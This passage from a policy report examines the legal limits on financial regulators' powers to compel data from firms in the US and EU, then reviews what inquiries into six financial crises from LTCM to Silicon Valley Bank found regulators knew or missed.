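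> To assess whether borrowing by investment funds threatens US financial stability, this Office requires the following information about each of the bank's twenty largest investment-fund borrowers, as of the close of business on 30 June: the fund's name and legal entity identifier, the amount it owes, the type and value of its collateral, and the earliest date the bank can demand repayment. The bank has fifteen business days to answer from existing records in the attached format, and five business days to send objections or proposed changes to the official named below.

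The first clause ties the demand to the purpose in the OFR's statute. The fixed date, the list of items and the limit of twenty borrowers specify exactly what the bank should send, and each item bears on whether a fund could fail and how quickly its lenders could pull out. The identifier, a standard code for a company, lets officials match the five banks' answers. The last sentence invites the kind of negotiation that Jackson expected, so a bank that didn't negotiate would have a harder time in court.

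If the fund is among each bank's twenty largest borrowers, sending the same demand to all five banks reveals its debt of 40. Officials do not have to suspect the fund or even know its name. Morton Salt is much stricter about vague demands than about demands that cover firms nobody suspects, and a monitoring body mainly needs to make the second kind. Because of the limit of twenty, a fund that borrowed modest amounts from thirty banks might not appear on any list.

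### Self-incrimination and required records

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people, but not companies, from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. The Supreme Court explained in Morton Salt that companies cannot claim the same privacy as individuals because they have a collective impact on society and get from it the privilege of acting as artificial persons. The rule also has a practical reason, since most evidence of corporate wrongdoing is in corporate files and a company that could withhold them would be very hard to regulate.

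An executive who holds a company's records cannot refuse to produce them on the ground that doing so might incriminate him. In Braswell v. United States (1988), the Court required the president of two companies to produce their records, although prosecutors could not tell a jury that he personally had handed them over. He could still decline to answer questions about himself. A body that relies on documents and data therefore faces refusals on this ground less often than one that relies on interviews.

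Individuals who run a business without forming a company can claim the privilege against self-incrimination, but it protects them less when the law requires them to keep the records. In Shapiro v. United States (1948), a fruit wholesaler had to produce sales records that wartime price rules obliged him to keep, and the government used them to prosecute him. The Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. It set limits in Marchetti v. United States and Grosso v. United States (both 1968), when it refused to let the government punish gamblers for failing to register or pay a tax, because complying would have exposed them to prosecution. The rules in those cases singled out people suspected of crime, so a standing requirement that all lenders report figures they would keep anyway is much closer to Shapiro.

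California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974) is the most useful precedent for standing reporting requirements. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records of their customers' transactions and led to rules that required them to report cash transactions above $10,000. The reports required neither suspicion nor a judge's approval. The Supreme Court upheld the system, but two justices in the majority warned that a significant extension of the reports would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial records reveal a lot about a person's life. That concern matters more since Carpenter v. United States (2018), which required a warrant for a phone company's records of a customer's movements, though the Court expected subpoenas to remain sufficient in most investigations. An oversight body that asks about loans between banks and funds, and leaves out details of individual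 customers, mostly avoids this privacy problem.

### Objections and fines

A firm must have a chance to object to a demand for information before the government punishes it for refusing. In Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Court considered a city rule that required hotels to keep details of their guests and show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because the owner could not first ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the records. The Court recognised an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing and mining. A lawmaker should not count on this exception for a new industry, and does not need it if a judge reviews the demand before any penalty, as with the OFR.

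In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through in-house proceedings. The Seventh Amendment gives defendants a right to a jury in such cases because the penalty is meant to punish and the claim resembles common-law fraud. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that the ruling might call into question more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose penalties.

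Two years later, the Court upheld a different kind of fine, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million over their handling of customers' location data. Both paid, then argued that they had a right to a jury. The Court ruled against them 8–1 in June 2026 because an FCC order does not bind anyone. A company can refuse to pay and wait for the Department of Justice to sue, and a jury then considers the facts afresh. Until the government wins, no interest accrues and the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against the company in its other proceedings. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* notes that the Court relied partly on the statute's explicit right to a jury, so lawmakers who want the same result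 should write that right into the law.

The FCC model would give a monitoring body a weak power to fine. The Department of Justice has five years to sue in FCC cases and may decide that a late report is not worth a trial. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress could let the body bring its own lawsuits. The scope of Jarkesy is also unclear. A fine for a false report closely resembles a fine for fraud, but a fine for a late one has no obvious common-law equivalent, and the Court has sometimes let agencies decide cases about purely statutory duties without a jury.

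A judge can still order a firm to hand over data. For a monitoring body, that order is more useful than a fine, which punishes the firm but may leave officials without the data. Trump v. Slaughter, the dispute over the President's power to dismiss agency heads, concerns who controls an agency, not what firms must tell it.

### Trade secrets

A firm cannot refuse a lawful demand just because the answer contains a trade secret, but it may be entitled to compensation if the government later reveals the secret. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) test data on its pesticides so that it could sell them. The EPA could use the data to assess rival products and could publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, and that the government must pay if it takes it. From 1972 to 1978 the statute promised confidentiality,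 so if the EPA broke that promise by using or disclosing data submitted in those years, it could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after 1978, because the law by then set out what the EPA might do with it.

Designers of an oversight body should settle the rules on sharing information before the first report arrives, because changing them later may be difficult. A promise of total secrecy may also prevent the body from taking steps it later finds necessary, such as warning the public about a particular firm.

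Advance notice may not be enough when a firm has little choice. Monsanto got a government licence in exchange for its data. In Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies list the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), a case about raisin growers, the Supreme Court said that ordinary selling is not a special benefit that the government can make conditional on giving up property. A state that licenses an activity therefore has a stronger legal position than one that demands secrets from everyone in a market. The risk comes mainly from publication, however, which the OFR's duty of confidentiality largely rules out.

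The Trade Secrets Act also supports confidentiality by making it a crime for federal officials to reveal trade secrets without legal authority. In Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader (2019), the Supreme Court held that firms no longer have to prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm to qualify for the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential business information. It is enough that they keep the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. An oversight body should therefore put that assurance in writing on the form that firms fill out.

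### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, and firms have begun to use it to challenge reporting requirements. The results depend mostly on who reads the report and whether the firm must state facts or opinions.

In Full Value Advisors v. SEC (2011), an investment manager refused to file the quarterly list of holdings that the SEC requires from large managers, arguing that the list would reveal its strategy and that the requirement violated its free-speech rights by forcing it to speak. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the free-speech argument against disclosure to the SEC alone. It reasoned that government could not function if every form raised a free-speech claim, and that the agency was the only audience for this one. The court did not rule on publication because the SEC had not yet decided whether to keep the manager's list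 confidential.

In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), however, the federal appeals court for the western states found that a California reporting law probably violated the First Amendment. The law required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and the state would publish the reports. X, formerly Twitter, sued, and the court found that the law forced companies to state views on controversial subjects and went further than it needed to. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those parts of the law.

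Courts have ruled against disclosure requirements even when the information was supposed to stay confidential. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors in confidence. Donors might fear exposure, and the state had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms on its website. The state also could not show that it used the lists much to start investigations. In NetChoice v. Bonta (2024), an appeals court found another California requirement probably unconstitutional. It made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and give the state these assessments on request, although the assessments were confidential.

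These rulings are not much of an obstacle to collecting loan data from the five banks, because the amount of a loan is a fact and the OFR must keep it secret. Requiring an AI developer to report its test results also looks fairly safe, but requiring its opinion on which lawful outputs are harmful would be much easier to challenge in court. The ruling on charities suggests that a body that collects data from everyone should be able to show that it uses the data and can keep it safe.

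### Paperwork clearance

The Paperwork Reduction Act, which Congress passed in 1980 and rewrote in 1995, delays American agencies more often than the Constitution does. An agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people or firms must first get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's staff. The agency invites public comments for 60 days, revises the form and submits it to the OMB, which takes comments for another 30 days and has 60 days to decide. Approval lasts at most three years. If the agency skips these steps, it cannot penalise anyone for ignoring the form.

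The Act exempts investigations of specific firms, but it expressly covers general inquiries into a whole industry, which are a monitoring body's main work. The OFR could send the repaired demand to the five banks without approval, but would need approval to send it to thirty. Asking only nine firms avoids the delay of getting approval, but it leaves the tenth lender out of the total, and OMB rules presume that a survey of most of an industry reaches ten firms, even if the industry is small. In an emergency, the OMB can approve a form quickly for up to 180 days.

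The OMB can also refuse clearance. The Act lets independent agencies run by a board or commission overrule a refusal by majority vote. It lists the OFR as an independent agency, but the OFR has a single Director, so it cannot do this. A White House that did not want a particular question asked could therefore block a standing report, despite the Director's "sole discretion" over the OFR's powers. Lawmakers could prevent this by exempting a monitoring body from clearance or by setting a short deadline after which approval is automatic. Either change would weaken the check on duplicate forms that the Act was meant to provide.

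### The European Union

The leading European rulings come from competition cases, in which the European Commission suspects firms of breaking the law. They do not apply directly to the ESRB, but they matter for bodies that put questions to firms themselves, as the Commission can now do with AI developers.

Companies in the EU have slightly more protection from self-incrimination than in the United States. In Orkem v. Commission (1989), the European Commission had ordered a French chemical company to answer questions about a suspected cartel among plastics makers. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that Orkem had to supply facts and documents even if they helped to prove a violation, but did not have to give answers that amounted to admitting one. The Commission could ask when meetings took place and who attended, but could not ask Orkem to describe its part in a price-fixing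 arrangement. Individuals have a broader right. In DB v. Consob (2021), which concerned an insider-trading investigation in Italy, the Court held that a person may stay silent if the answers could lead to a criminal penalty or one of similar severity. These rules will rarely limit a body that asks for figures, but they might limit one that asks a firm to explain why its controls failed.

EU courts also examine an agency's reasons closely. In HeidelbergCement v. Commission (2016), the Commission had sent cement producers a very long questionnaire more than two years after its first inspections. The decision requiring them to answer described the suspected violations only vaguely. The Court annulled it because neither the company nor a judge could tell from those reasons whether the Commission needed all the information. The Court might have accepted vague reasons at the start of an investigation,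 but by this stage the Commission knew enough to be precise. This suggests that a monitoring body can give fairly general reasons for an early, exploratory request, but that later requests on the same subject should say what the earlier ones revealed.

The case of Meta Platforms Ireland, part of the company that owns Facebook, concerns how much irrelevant and private material a request may cover. In 2020 the Commission ordered the company to hand over documents containing certain search terms. *Meta loses court battle with European Commission* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that the request covered three managers and that the terms included very common phrases such as "big question" and "for free". The company, which faced a possible fine of €8 million a day, objected that the search would catch many irrelevant documents and invade its employees' privacy.

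After a judge intervened, the Commission agreed to a virtual data room for documents containing sensitive personal data. A small number of officials could examine them there, with Meta's lawyers present, before any went into the case file. In 2023 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, upheld the amended requests. It was the court's first review of a competition request that used search terms, according to CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain. The Irish Examiner's *EU court rejects Meta challenge against EU antitrust requests for information* reported Meta's statement that it had handed over more than a million documents since 2019. Even a firm that challenges requests in court may therefore be complying with most of what an agency wants.

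Meta appealed, and in February 2026 Advocate General Athanasios Rantos advised the Court of Justice of the European Union to reject both appeals (*Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals*, 2026). He argues that the Commission does not have to show that each document is relevant, and that the number of irrelevant ones does not decide whether a request is lawful. He also thinks the Commission may collect documents that mix personal and business information without using a data room, if they contain nothing sensitive. His opinion does not bind the judges, who were starting their deliberations when it was published.

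By that time the dispute had lasted almost six years. An appeal to the Court of Justice does not normally suspend the challenged decision, so the Commission could get the documents before a final ruling. A body that monitors for financial crises would need the same rule, because a crisis would be over long before the litigation ended.

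## What crisis inquiries found that regulators could not see

Official inquiries and other post-mortems of six financial crises between 1998 and 2023 help distinguish cases where regulators never asked for the crucial data from cases where they had it but did little with it. Nobody had gathered the crucial data on Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, the US Treasury market in 2020, Archegos in 2021 or, for the most part, UK pension funds in 2022. At Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, supervisors held the data but did not act on it in time. Both failures occurred in the 2008 crisis, when officials knew little about the insurer AIG or the derivatives and repo markets but a great deal about Lehman Brothers.

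### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a US hedge fund, borrowed heavily to bet that the extra return on riskier and less easily sold assets would shrink. When Russia defaulted on debt in August 1998, investors worldwide moved to safer assets, and the bets failed in many markets at once. The fund lost almost 90% of its capital between January and September. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) then brought the fund's main creditors together, and fourteen firms put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund.

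According to *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, a default by the fund might have cost the 17 most exposed firms $3 billion to $5 billion in total, which would not have bankrupted the major creditors. The Federal Reserve was more worried that these creditors would all sell at once and that some markets would stop working.

The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published its own account, *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). LTCM had repo deals with about 75 firms and privately traded derivatives with about 50, and none of them effectively limited its total borrowing. Most held enough collateral to cover what LTCM owed them at the time, so they recorded little or no exposure.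 Regulators also subtracted collateral when they measured exposure. Bank examiners concentrated on each bank's largest exposures after collateral, and LTCM was not among them. Some securities firms voluntarily sent the SEC and the CFTC lists of their derivatives affiliates' 20 largest exposures, but these were also net of collateral and normally left out the names. If the five banks in the earlier example had each held collateral worth 8 against a loan of 8, their reported exposures would have added up to zero.

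Several agencies had partial information. In March 1998 the CFTC received LTCM's accounts for the end of 1997, which showed assets of about 28 times its capital and derivatives with a face value of more than $1 trillion. CFTC staff reviewed more than 1,000 such accounts each year, mainly to look for rule-breaking, and found none in LTCM's. The Federal Reserve had surveyed large banks about hedge funds that winter. The banks named LTCM as one of the large funds and described their own controls as adequate, and examiners did not check those controls. The SEC heard of LTCM's troubles in August, asked the securities firms it regulated about their exposure, and learned that any exposure was in affiliates outside its authority. According to GAO, no agency thought its information important enough to share with the others.

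Sharing information might not have been enough. LTCM's leverage ratio of 28 was extreme for a hedge fund, since most of those that borrowed had a ratio below 2, but it was ordinary for a Wall Street firm. Goldman Sachs was at 34 and Merrill Lynch at 30. LTCM was dangerous because it held very large positions in particular markets and made similar bets in all of them, which a leverage ratio doesn't measure. GAO thought that even well-coordinated regulators might have missed the danger as long as they subtracted collateral from exposures.

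The President's Working Group on Financial Markets proposed that larger hedge funds already registered with the CFTC report quarterly instead of annually and include measures of market risk, such as stress tests, in reports that would be published. Extending these requirements to unregistered hedge funds would take an act of Congress. The group also wanted the SEC, the CFTC and the Treasury to be able to demand information from securities firms' unregulated affiliates, including their exposure to each borrower by name, although Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, declined to endorse that part. GAO noted that the group made no recommendations on how regulators should coordinate. Congress did not pass the hedge fund law, and most large hedge funds began reporting to regulators only in 2012, on Form PF.

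### AIG, derivatives and repo, 2008

AIG sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller compensates the buyer if a loan or bond goes bad. By 2007 it had sold swaps and similar derivatives covering about $500 billion, while its whole business had about $100 billion in capital (Levine, 2010, *The Governance of Financial Regulation*). The buyers could demand collateral as the underlying mortgage securities lost value. In September 2008 those demands soared just as lenders stopped renewing AIG's short-term loans, and the Federal Reserve had to rescue it.

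Each buyer knew about its own contracts with AIG but not about the other buyers' contracts. No authority had added them up, because in 2000 Congress had exempted privately traded derivatives from most oversight. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, found that AIG's senior managers did not understand the terms of the contracts. It also said that AIG had put much of this business in London and picked a weak federal regulator (reproduced in Insurance Journal, 2011). A subpoena to AIG's head office might therefore have produced a poor answer, whereas regular reports from the buyers would have revealed the total.

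Officials knew just as little about other derivatives. A month before Lehman failed, the New York Fed was still trying to find out who would lose money on Lehman's derivatives contracts. The commission concluded that officials believed financial firms had spread their risks widely when in fact they had concentrated them. In the summer of 2007, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary assured the public that the trouble in subprime mortgages would stay contained.

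The repo market, where investment banks borrowed much of their money overnight, was also largely hidden. Regulators assumed that a firm with good collateral could always borrow. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that they were as surprised as the borrowers when lenders stopped lending to weak firms, whatever collateral they offered. Even a complete record of repo loans in 2006 would not have shown officials how lenders would behave when frightened. The Dodd-Frank Act later required firms to report their derivatives trades, but regulators took much longer to collect data on repo.

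### The Treasury market, March 2020

When COVID-19 spread in March 2020, investors sold even US Treasury bonds, which they normally buy in a panic. Feldberg writes that the authorities could not tell who was selling billions of dollars' worth of them or who had borrowed too much through repo. Banks, unlike securities dealers, did not report their Treasury trades. Officials had little data on repo deals that two firms made directly, without a clearing house. Hedge funds were large sellers, but their Form PF filings came too late to help during the panic because the big funds had up to two months after the end of each quarter to file.

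Officials knew about some of these gaps. The OFR and the Financial Stability Oversight Council were trying to close the repo gap by 2012, but according to Feldberg it was still mostly open eight years later. The Federal Reserve calmed the market anyway by lending enormous sums and promising to buy assets it had never bought, including corporate bonds. Feldberg claims only that better data might have allowed a more targeted rescue. He also wants the OFR, his former employer, to lead the work on data, so he is not a neutral judge of the remedy. Large banks began reporting their Treasury trades in September 2022, and the OFR began collecting data on direct repo deals later.

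### Archegos, 2021

Archegos, the family office of the investor Bill Hwang, placed most of its bets through total return swaps, in which a bank typically buys shares and passes the gains and losses on to its client for a fee. Because the bank owns the shares, Archegos did not appear in public lists of large shareholders, and as a family office it did not have to file Form PF. In March 2021 shares in ViacomCBS, a media company and one of its biggest holdings, fell sharply, and Archegos could not meet its banks' demands for more collateral. Goldman Sachs and some other banks sold the shares quickly and lost little, while slower banks sold into a falling market.

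| Bank | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | $5.5 billion |
| Nomura | $2.9 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | $0.9 billion |
| UBS | $0.9 billion |
| MUFG | $0.3 billion |
| Mizuho | $0.1 billion |

In 2010 Congress ordered firms to report swaps on single shares, but the SEC's reporting requirement took effect only in November 2021, eight months after Archegos defaulted. European banks already had to report theirs, and staff at the European Securities and Markets Authority later used those reports to trace how quickly Archegos's positions had grown in the weeks before it collapsed. Some of the evidence was therefore in a database before the default, though a dangerous client is much easier to find when you already know its name.

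Credit Suisse had enough data of its own to act on. The law firm it hired to investigate, Paul, Weiss, found that the bank's estimated exposure to Archegos had reached more than ten times its internal limit in 2020 and that the bank had not responded adequately. Archegos had also lied to its banks about its positions, and a New York jury convicted its founder, Bill Hwang, of fraud in 2024.

### UK pension funds, 2022

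The funds that borrowed on behalf of UK pension schemes had pledged government bonds, known as gilts, as collateral. After the government announced large tax cuts on 23 September 2022, gilt prices plunged and the funds had to find more collateral. On 27 September fund managers told the Bank of England that several funds would probably have to start winding up the next morning. The Bank learned how urgent the danger was from these conversations, not from a standing report. It then announced that it would buy long-dated gilts and spent £19.3 billion on them over the next two and a half weeks.

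Responsibility for the funds was divided. The Pensions Regulator oversaw the schemes and the Financial Conduct Authority oversaw many of the managers, but a large share of the funds were based in Ireland and Luxembourg. Nobody routinely collected data on every fund's borrowing and spare collateral in one place.

The Bank had seen the general danger, however. In 2018 its Financial Policy Committee examined whether pension funds and other investors could meet collateral demands if interest rates suddenly rose by one percentage point, and in 2019 the Pensions Regulator surveyed large schemes about their borrowing. In September 2022 the yield on 30-year gilts rose by more than a percentage point in less than a week. The 2018 exercise had assumed too mild a shock, and officials had not kept its results up to date. UK regulators now expect the funds to be able to withstand a rise of at least 2.5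 percentage points.

### Lehman Brothers, 2008

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The bankruptcy court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate, and his team interviewed more than 250 people and reviewed about 35 million pages. Valukas (2010) told Congress in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* that the SEC and the New York Fed had teams inside the firm from March 2008. Both received daily reports on its liquidity, meaning the cash and easily sold assets it could use to pay debts as they fell due.

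In 2008, the SEC and the New York Fed each knew something about Lehman's liquidity that the other needed. In June, Citibank made Lehman deposit $2 billion with it, which Lehman kept counting as available. The SEC knew this and disapproved but did nothing, and the New York Fed did not find out until late August. JPMorgan had also taken $5 billion in collateral. The New York Fed knew this by July, and by 20 August it had realised that Lehman was counting nearly all of that money too. It did not tell the SEC, which found out on 12 September. Together, the two agencies could have known that about $7 billion of a reported $40 billion was unavailable. Lehman announced on 10 September that it had about $41 billion, but two days later it had less than $2 billion that it could readily turn into cash.

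The chairmen of the SEC and the Federal Reserve had personally negotiated an agreement to exchange information, but their staffs did not follow through. The SEC refused to give the New York Fed its analyses of Lehman's liquidity because they were drafts.

The SEC also received monthly figures on Lehman's risk-taking. Lehman had told the agency in writing that the firm-wide risk limit could not be exceeded under any circumstances. In October 2007 SEC staff learned that Lehman was more than 20% over the limit, which it had recently raised. They asked only whether the right people at Lehman knew. Lehman ended the breach by raising the limit again. The SEC knew that Lehman's stress tests left out commercial property, one of the firm's riskiest businesses. The tests the SEC saw estimated losses of less than $4 billion, while experimental versions that included the missing assets estimated $9.4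 billion in one case and $13.4 billion in another.

Officials did miss one important fact, that Lehman moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of each quarter. It used a device called Repo 105, which treated short-term borrowing against securities as a sale of those securities. Valukas found no sign that the SEC had asked even basic questions about such transactions, and no evidence that Lehman had withheld anything an agency requested. A subpoena would have added little here. Officials needed to ask follow-up questions, such as whether other banks held deposits like Citibank's.

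Some of the information officials had was also unreliable. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Bankruptcy of Lehman* reports that none of the bankers who met at the New York Fed on Lehman's last weekend believed the value Lehman gave for its property holdings. If those assets were worth half the stated figure, Lehman had no capital left.

Neither the SEC nor the New York Fed accepted responsibility for acting on what it knew about Lehman. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, told Valukas that his agency regulated only Lehman's securities-dealing subsidiary. Valukas disagreed, because Lehman had joined a voluntary programme that gave the SEC oversight of the whole group. The New York Fed understood the danger but regarded itself as a lender. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) collected an email from June 2008 in which Bill Dudley, a senior New York Fed official, wrote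 that Lehman might already have faced a full-blown liquidity crisis without the Federal Reserve's emergency lending to securities dealers. After Lehman failed, the SEC closed its programme, and the two remaining large investment banks, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, came under the Federal Reserve.

### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March, when it expected customers to ask for another $100 billion. About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, but the authorities promised to protect all of them because they feared runs on other banks.

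The main facts about Silicon Valley Bank were public. At the end of 2022 its accounts showed unrealised losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to keep until they matured, against capital of about $16 billion. Supervisors knew much more. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, which are formal notices that a bank must fix something. That was about three times the number at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its own conduct, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision.

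The bank had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it responded to one breach by changing its model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their money, which made the risk appear smaller. Lehman had raised its limits to much the same effect. Supervisors had planned to lower their rating of the bank's handling of interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they finished. Barr's review concluded that supervisors had not fully understood the problems as the bank grew and had not forced it to fix the ones they found. He blamed this partly on looser rules after 2018 and on a culture that discouraged supervisors from being assertive, and called for faster and more forceful supervision. He did not treat a lack of power to obtain information as a cause.

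### Was information the problem?

In July 2010, the month the Dodd-Frank Act became law, the Brown University economist Ross Levine argued that regulators' lack of information was not the main cause of the 2008 crisis. In his view senior officials kept bad policies in place for years after learning what harm they did. He makes the case with four American examples:

- Regulators relied on credit ratings from agencies that took fees from the firms whose securities they rated, even after it was well known that the fees encouraged inflated ratings.
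- In 1996 the Federal Reserve let banks hold less capital against loans if they bought credit default swaps on them. A bank with $10 billion of loans could cut its capital from about $800 million to under $200 million. The Federal Reserve kept the policy although, by Levine's account, it knew by 2004 of growing problems in subprime mortgages and by 2006 of AIG's weakness.
- In 1998 the CFTC proposed more disclosure in the derivatives market. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC blocked it and then helped to persuade Congress to exempt the market.
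- In 2004 the SEC let the five largest investment banks calculate their required capital with their own risk models. It then assigned seven people to examine parent companies with more than $4 trillion in assets.

Lehman fits his argument very well, and so does Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, after Congress and the regulators had greatly expanded reporting. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reached a similar view of the regulators it studied, writing that they "had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it."

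The derivatives example fits Levine's conclusion less well. Officials who block disclosure have made a policy choice, as he says, but they then lack information. His own account of the swaps notes that Timothy Geithner, then head of the New York Fed, worried in 2004 that too little was known about them. Regulators could know that the market was growing and opaque without knowing that one insurer had sold protection on $500 billion. Levine has a good reply, though, which is that regulators can make firms produce missing data by withholding something the firms want. The Federal Reserve could have refused to let banks reduce their capital until they showed that the sellers of the swaps could pay.

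Levine's last example is weaker in its claim that the investment banks' borrowing soared relative to their capital after the SEC's 2004 decision. According to GAO's figures, Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and Lehman already had leverage of 28 to 34 times their capital in 1998, under the old rules. Levine also writes that no agency had any warning about LTCM, although the CFTC had the fund's accounts six months before the rescue. That helps his general argument only a little, since the accounts did not reveal what made the fund dangerous.

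| Case | What no authority had put together | What an authority had | Who supervised the whole firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTCM | Total positions across lenders | Annual accounts; a survey naming the fund | Nobody |
| AIG | Total swaps sold and collateral owed | Signs of weakness from 2006, by Levine's account | A weak regulator |
| Treasury market | Who was selling and borrowing | Dealers' trades; late hedge fund reports | Varied by seller |
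| Archegos | Total positions across banks | European swap reports | Nobody |
| UK pension funds | Current borrowing and spare collateral | A 2018 assessment; a 2019 survey | Split between several countries |
| Lehman | Its derivatives exposures; Repo 105 | Liquidity, risk limits, stress tests | The SEC, which disputed it |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Little of importance | 31 open findings; years of limit breaches | The Federal Reserve |

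Where one agency supervised the whole firm, it usually had the important data but hesitated to act on it. Data was missing mostly where no agency supervised the whole firm, or where the danger lay in the total of exposures spread across many firms. Levine's diagnosis is therefore more convincing for supervised banks than for the markets between them. Regular reports from lenders might have exposed the risks at AIG or Archegos, but would have done little about Lehman, whose supervisors already had staff on site. To address supervisors' failure to act, Levine proposed the Sentinel, a body whose only powers would be to obtain information and judge the regulators.

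### What the inquiries cannot show

Investigators know which firm failed, so they can pick the relevant document out of thousands, but the officials who first received it could not. A rule that flagged every firm with LTCM's ratio of assets to capital in 1998 would also have flagged Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch, which survived that year. Judging how good a warning the 31 findings at Silicon Valley Bank were would require counting the banks that had as many and did not fail. Valukas told Congress that no single government action would clearly have saved Lehman, though earlier action would have given it more chances of an orderly end.

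Agencies also investigate themselves. The four officials who reported on LTCM ran agencies that had missed it, and GAO, an outsider, criticised them for proposing nothing on coordination. Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, told the crisis commission that policymakers usually had "little time and imperfect information". That is true of Lehman's last weekend but less true of the preceding summer, when the New York Fed was withholding from the SEC what it knew about JPMorgan's collateral. An agency's review of itself can still be harsh, as Barr's was. But Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, objected that a single board member had produced it and that the others had not reviewed it before publication.

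Independent panels can also split along party lines. KUNC's *Human action and inaction caused 2008 financial crisis report concludes* (2011) notes that the crisis commission's six Democratic members endorsed its conclusions and all four Republicans dissented. Risk.net's *FCIC report* describes the Republicans' two dissents as inconsistent with each other. Commissioners can accept the same emails and filings and still disagree about causes, so inquiries are more reliable about who knew what, and when, than about how much those facts contributed to a crisis.

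The most serious gap in this evidence is that nobody investigates a crisis that did not happen. Suppose an official had noticed the fund with five lenders in time and persuaded the banks to lend it less. The fund would have shrunk, and there would have been nothing to investigate. Since supervisors keep most of their dealings with firms secret, outsiders would probably never have heard of the intervention. These six cases therefore cannot show how often information powers work, and an agency that claims to have prevented a crisis can seldom prove it.

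## How the powers were used in practice, 2010 to 2026

The crisis inquiries identified data that nobody had gathered in time. From 2010 the OFR had the power to gather it and a levy on banks to fund the work, but the OFR took more than fourteen years to begin a standing collection on the largest hidden part of the repo market. Other agencies were slow to share their data, firms objected to the cost and risk of reporting, and the Treasury cut the OFR's staff by half or more under both Trump administrations.

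### A weather service for finance

The idea for the OFR came from academics. Participants at a February 2009 conference on statistics in bank regulation concluded that regulators had lacked the data to see the crisis coming. That June, one of them proposed a National Weather Service for finance at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. It would follow transactions almost as they happened and warn of danger. Reuters reported in late 2013 that the group also spoke to officials at the Treasury and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and that Senator Jack Reed drafted the language in the Dodd-Frank Act that created the office.

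The Office of Financial Research (OFR) had to get most of its data from agencies and firms that had reasons to withhold it. Two years after the Dodd-Frank Act, according to American Banker's *Grand Vision for New Data Agency Meets Bureaucratic Reality*, the office still had no permanent director. Its supporters blamed turf fights for the slow start, while some Republicans called the office Orwellian. Richard Berner, a former Morgan Stanley economist, became its first director in 2013.

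By late 2013 the Office of Financial Research (OFR) had about 185 staff, and its director, Richard Berner, hoped for 300 in 2015. The office never reached that number. Its advisory panel said an economist with a doctorate could earn around $200,000 at the Federal Reserve but less than $120,000 at the OFR. The two were competing for the same people, because the Federal Reserve had set up its own financial stability unit at about the same time.

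The OFR's first big study quickly turned into a fight over regulation. In 2011 the Council wanted to know whether asset managers, which invest trillions of dollars for other people, could endanger financial stability. The managers had a strong interest in the answer because the Federal Reserve would regulate any that the Council designated as systemic. The OFR had few experts on the industry and borrowed one from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. Reuters' sources said that economists at the SEC, the industry's main regulator, did not answer invitations to the early meetings, and that SEC lawyers later tried to edit the drafts. Berner maintained that the SEC had been involved throughout.

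The study came out in September 2013. It warned that managers might borrow to raise returns or crowd into the same assets. The industry called it misleading, and the SEC, unusually, invited public comments on it. Even Reed said that the office had to "raise its game". Some of the criticism was probably fair, given how little expertise the OFR had, but the agency best placed to correct the study had stayed away from the early work.

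### Staff and money

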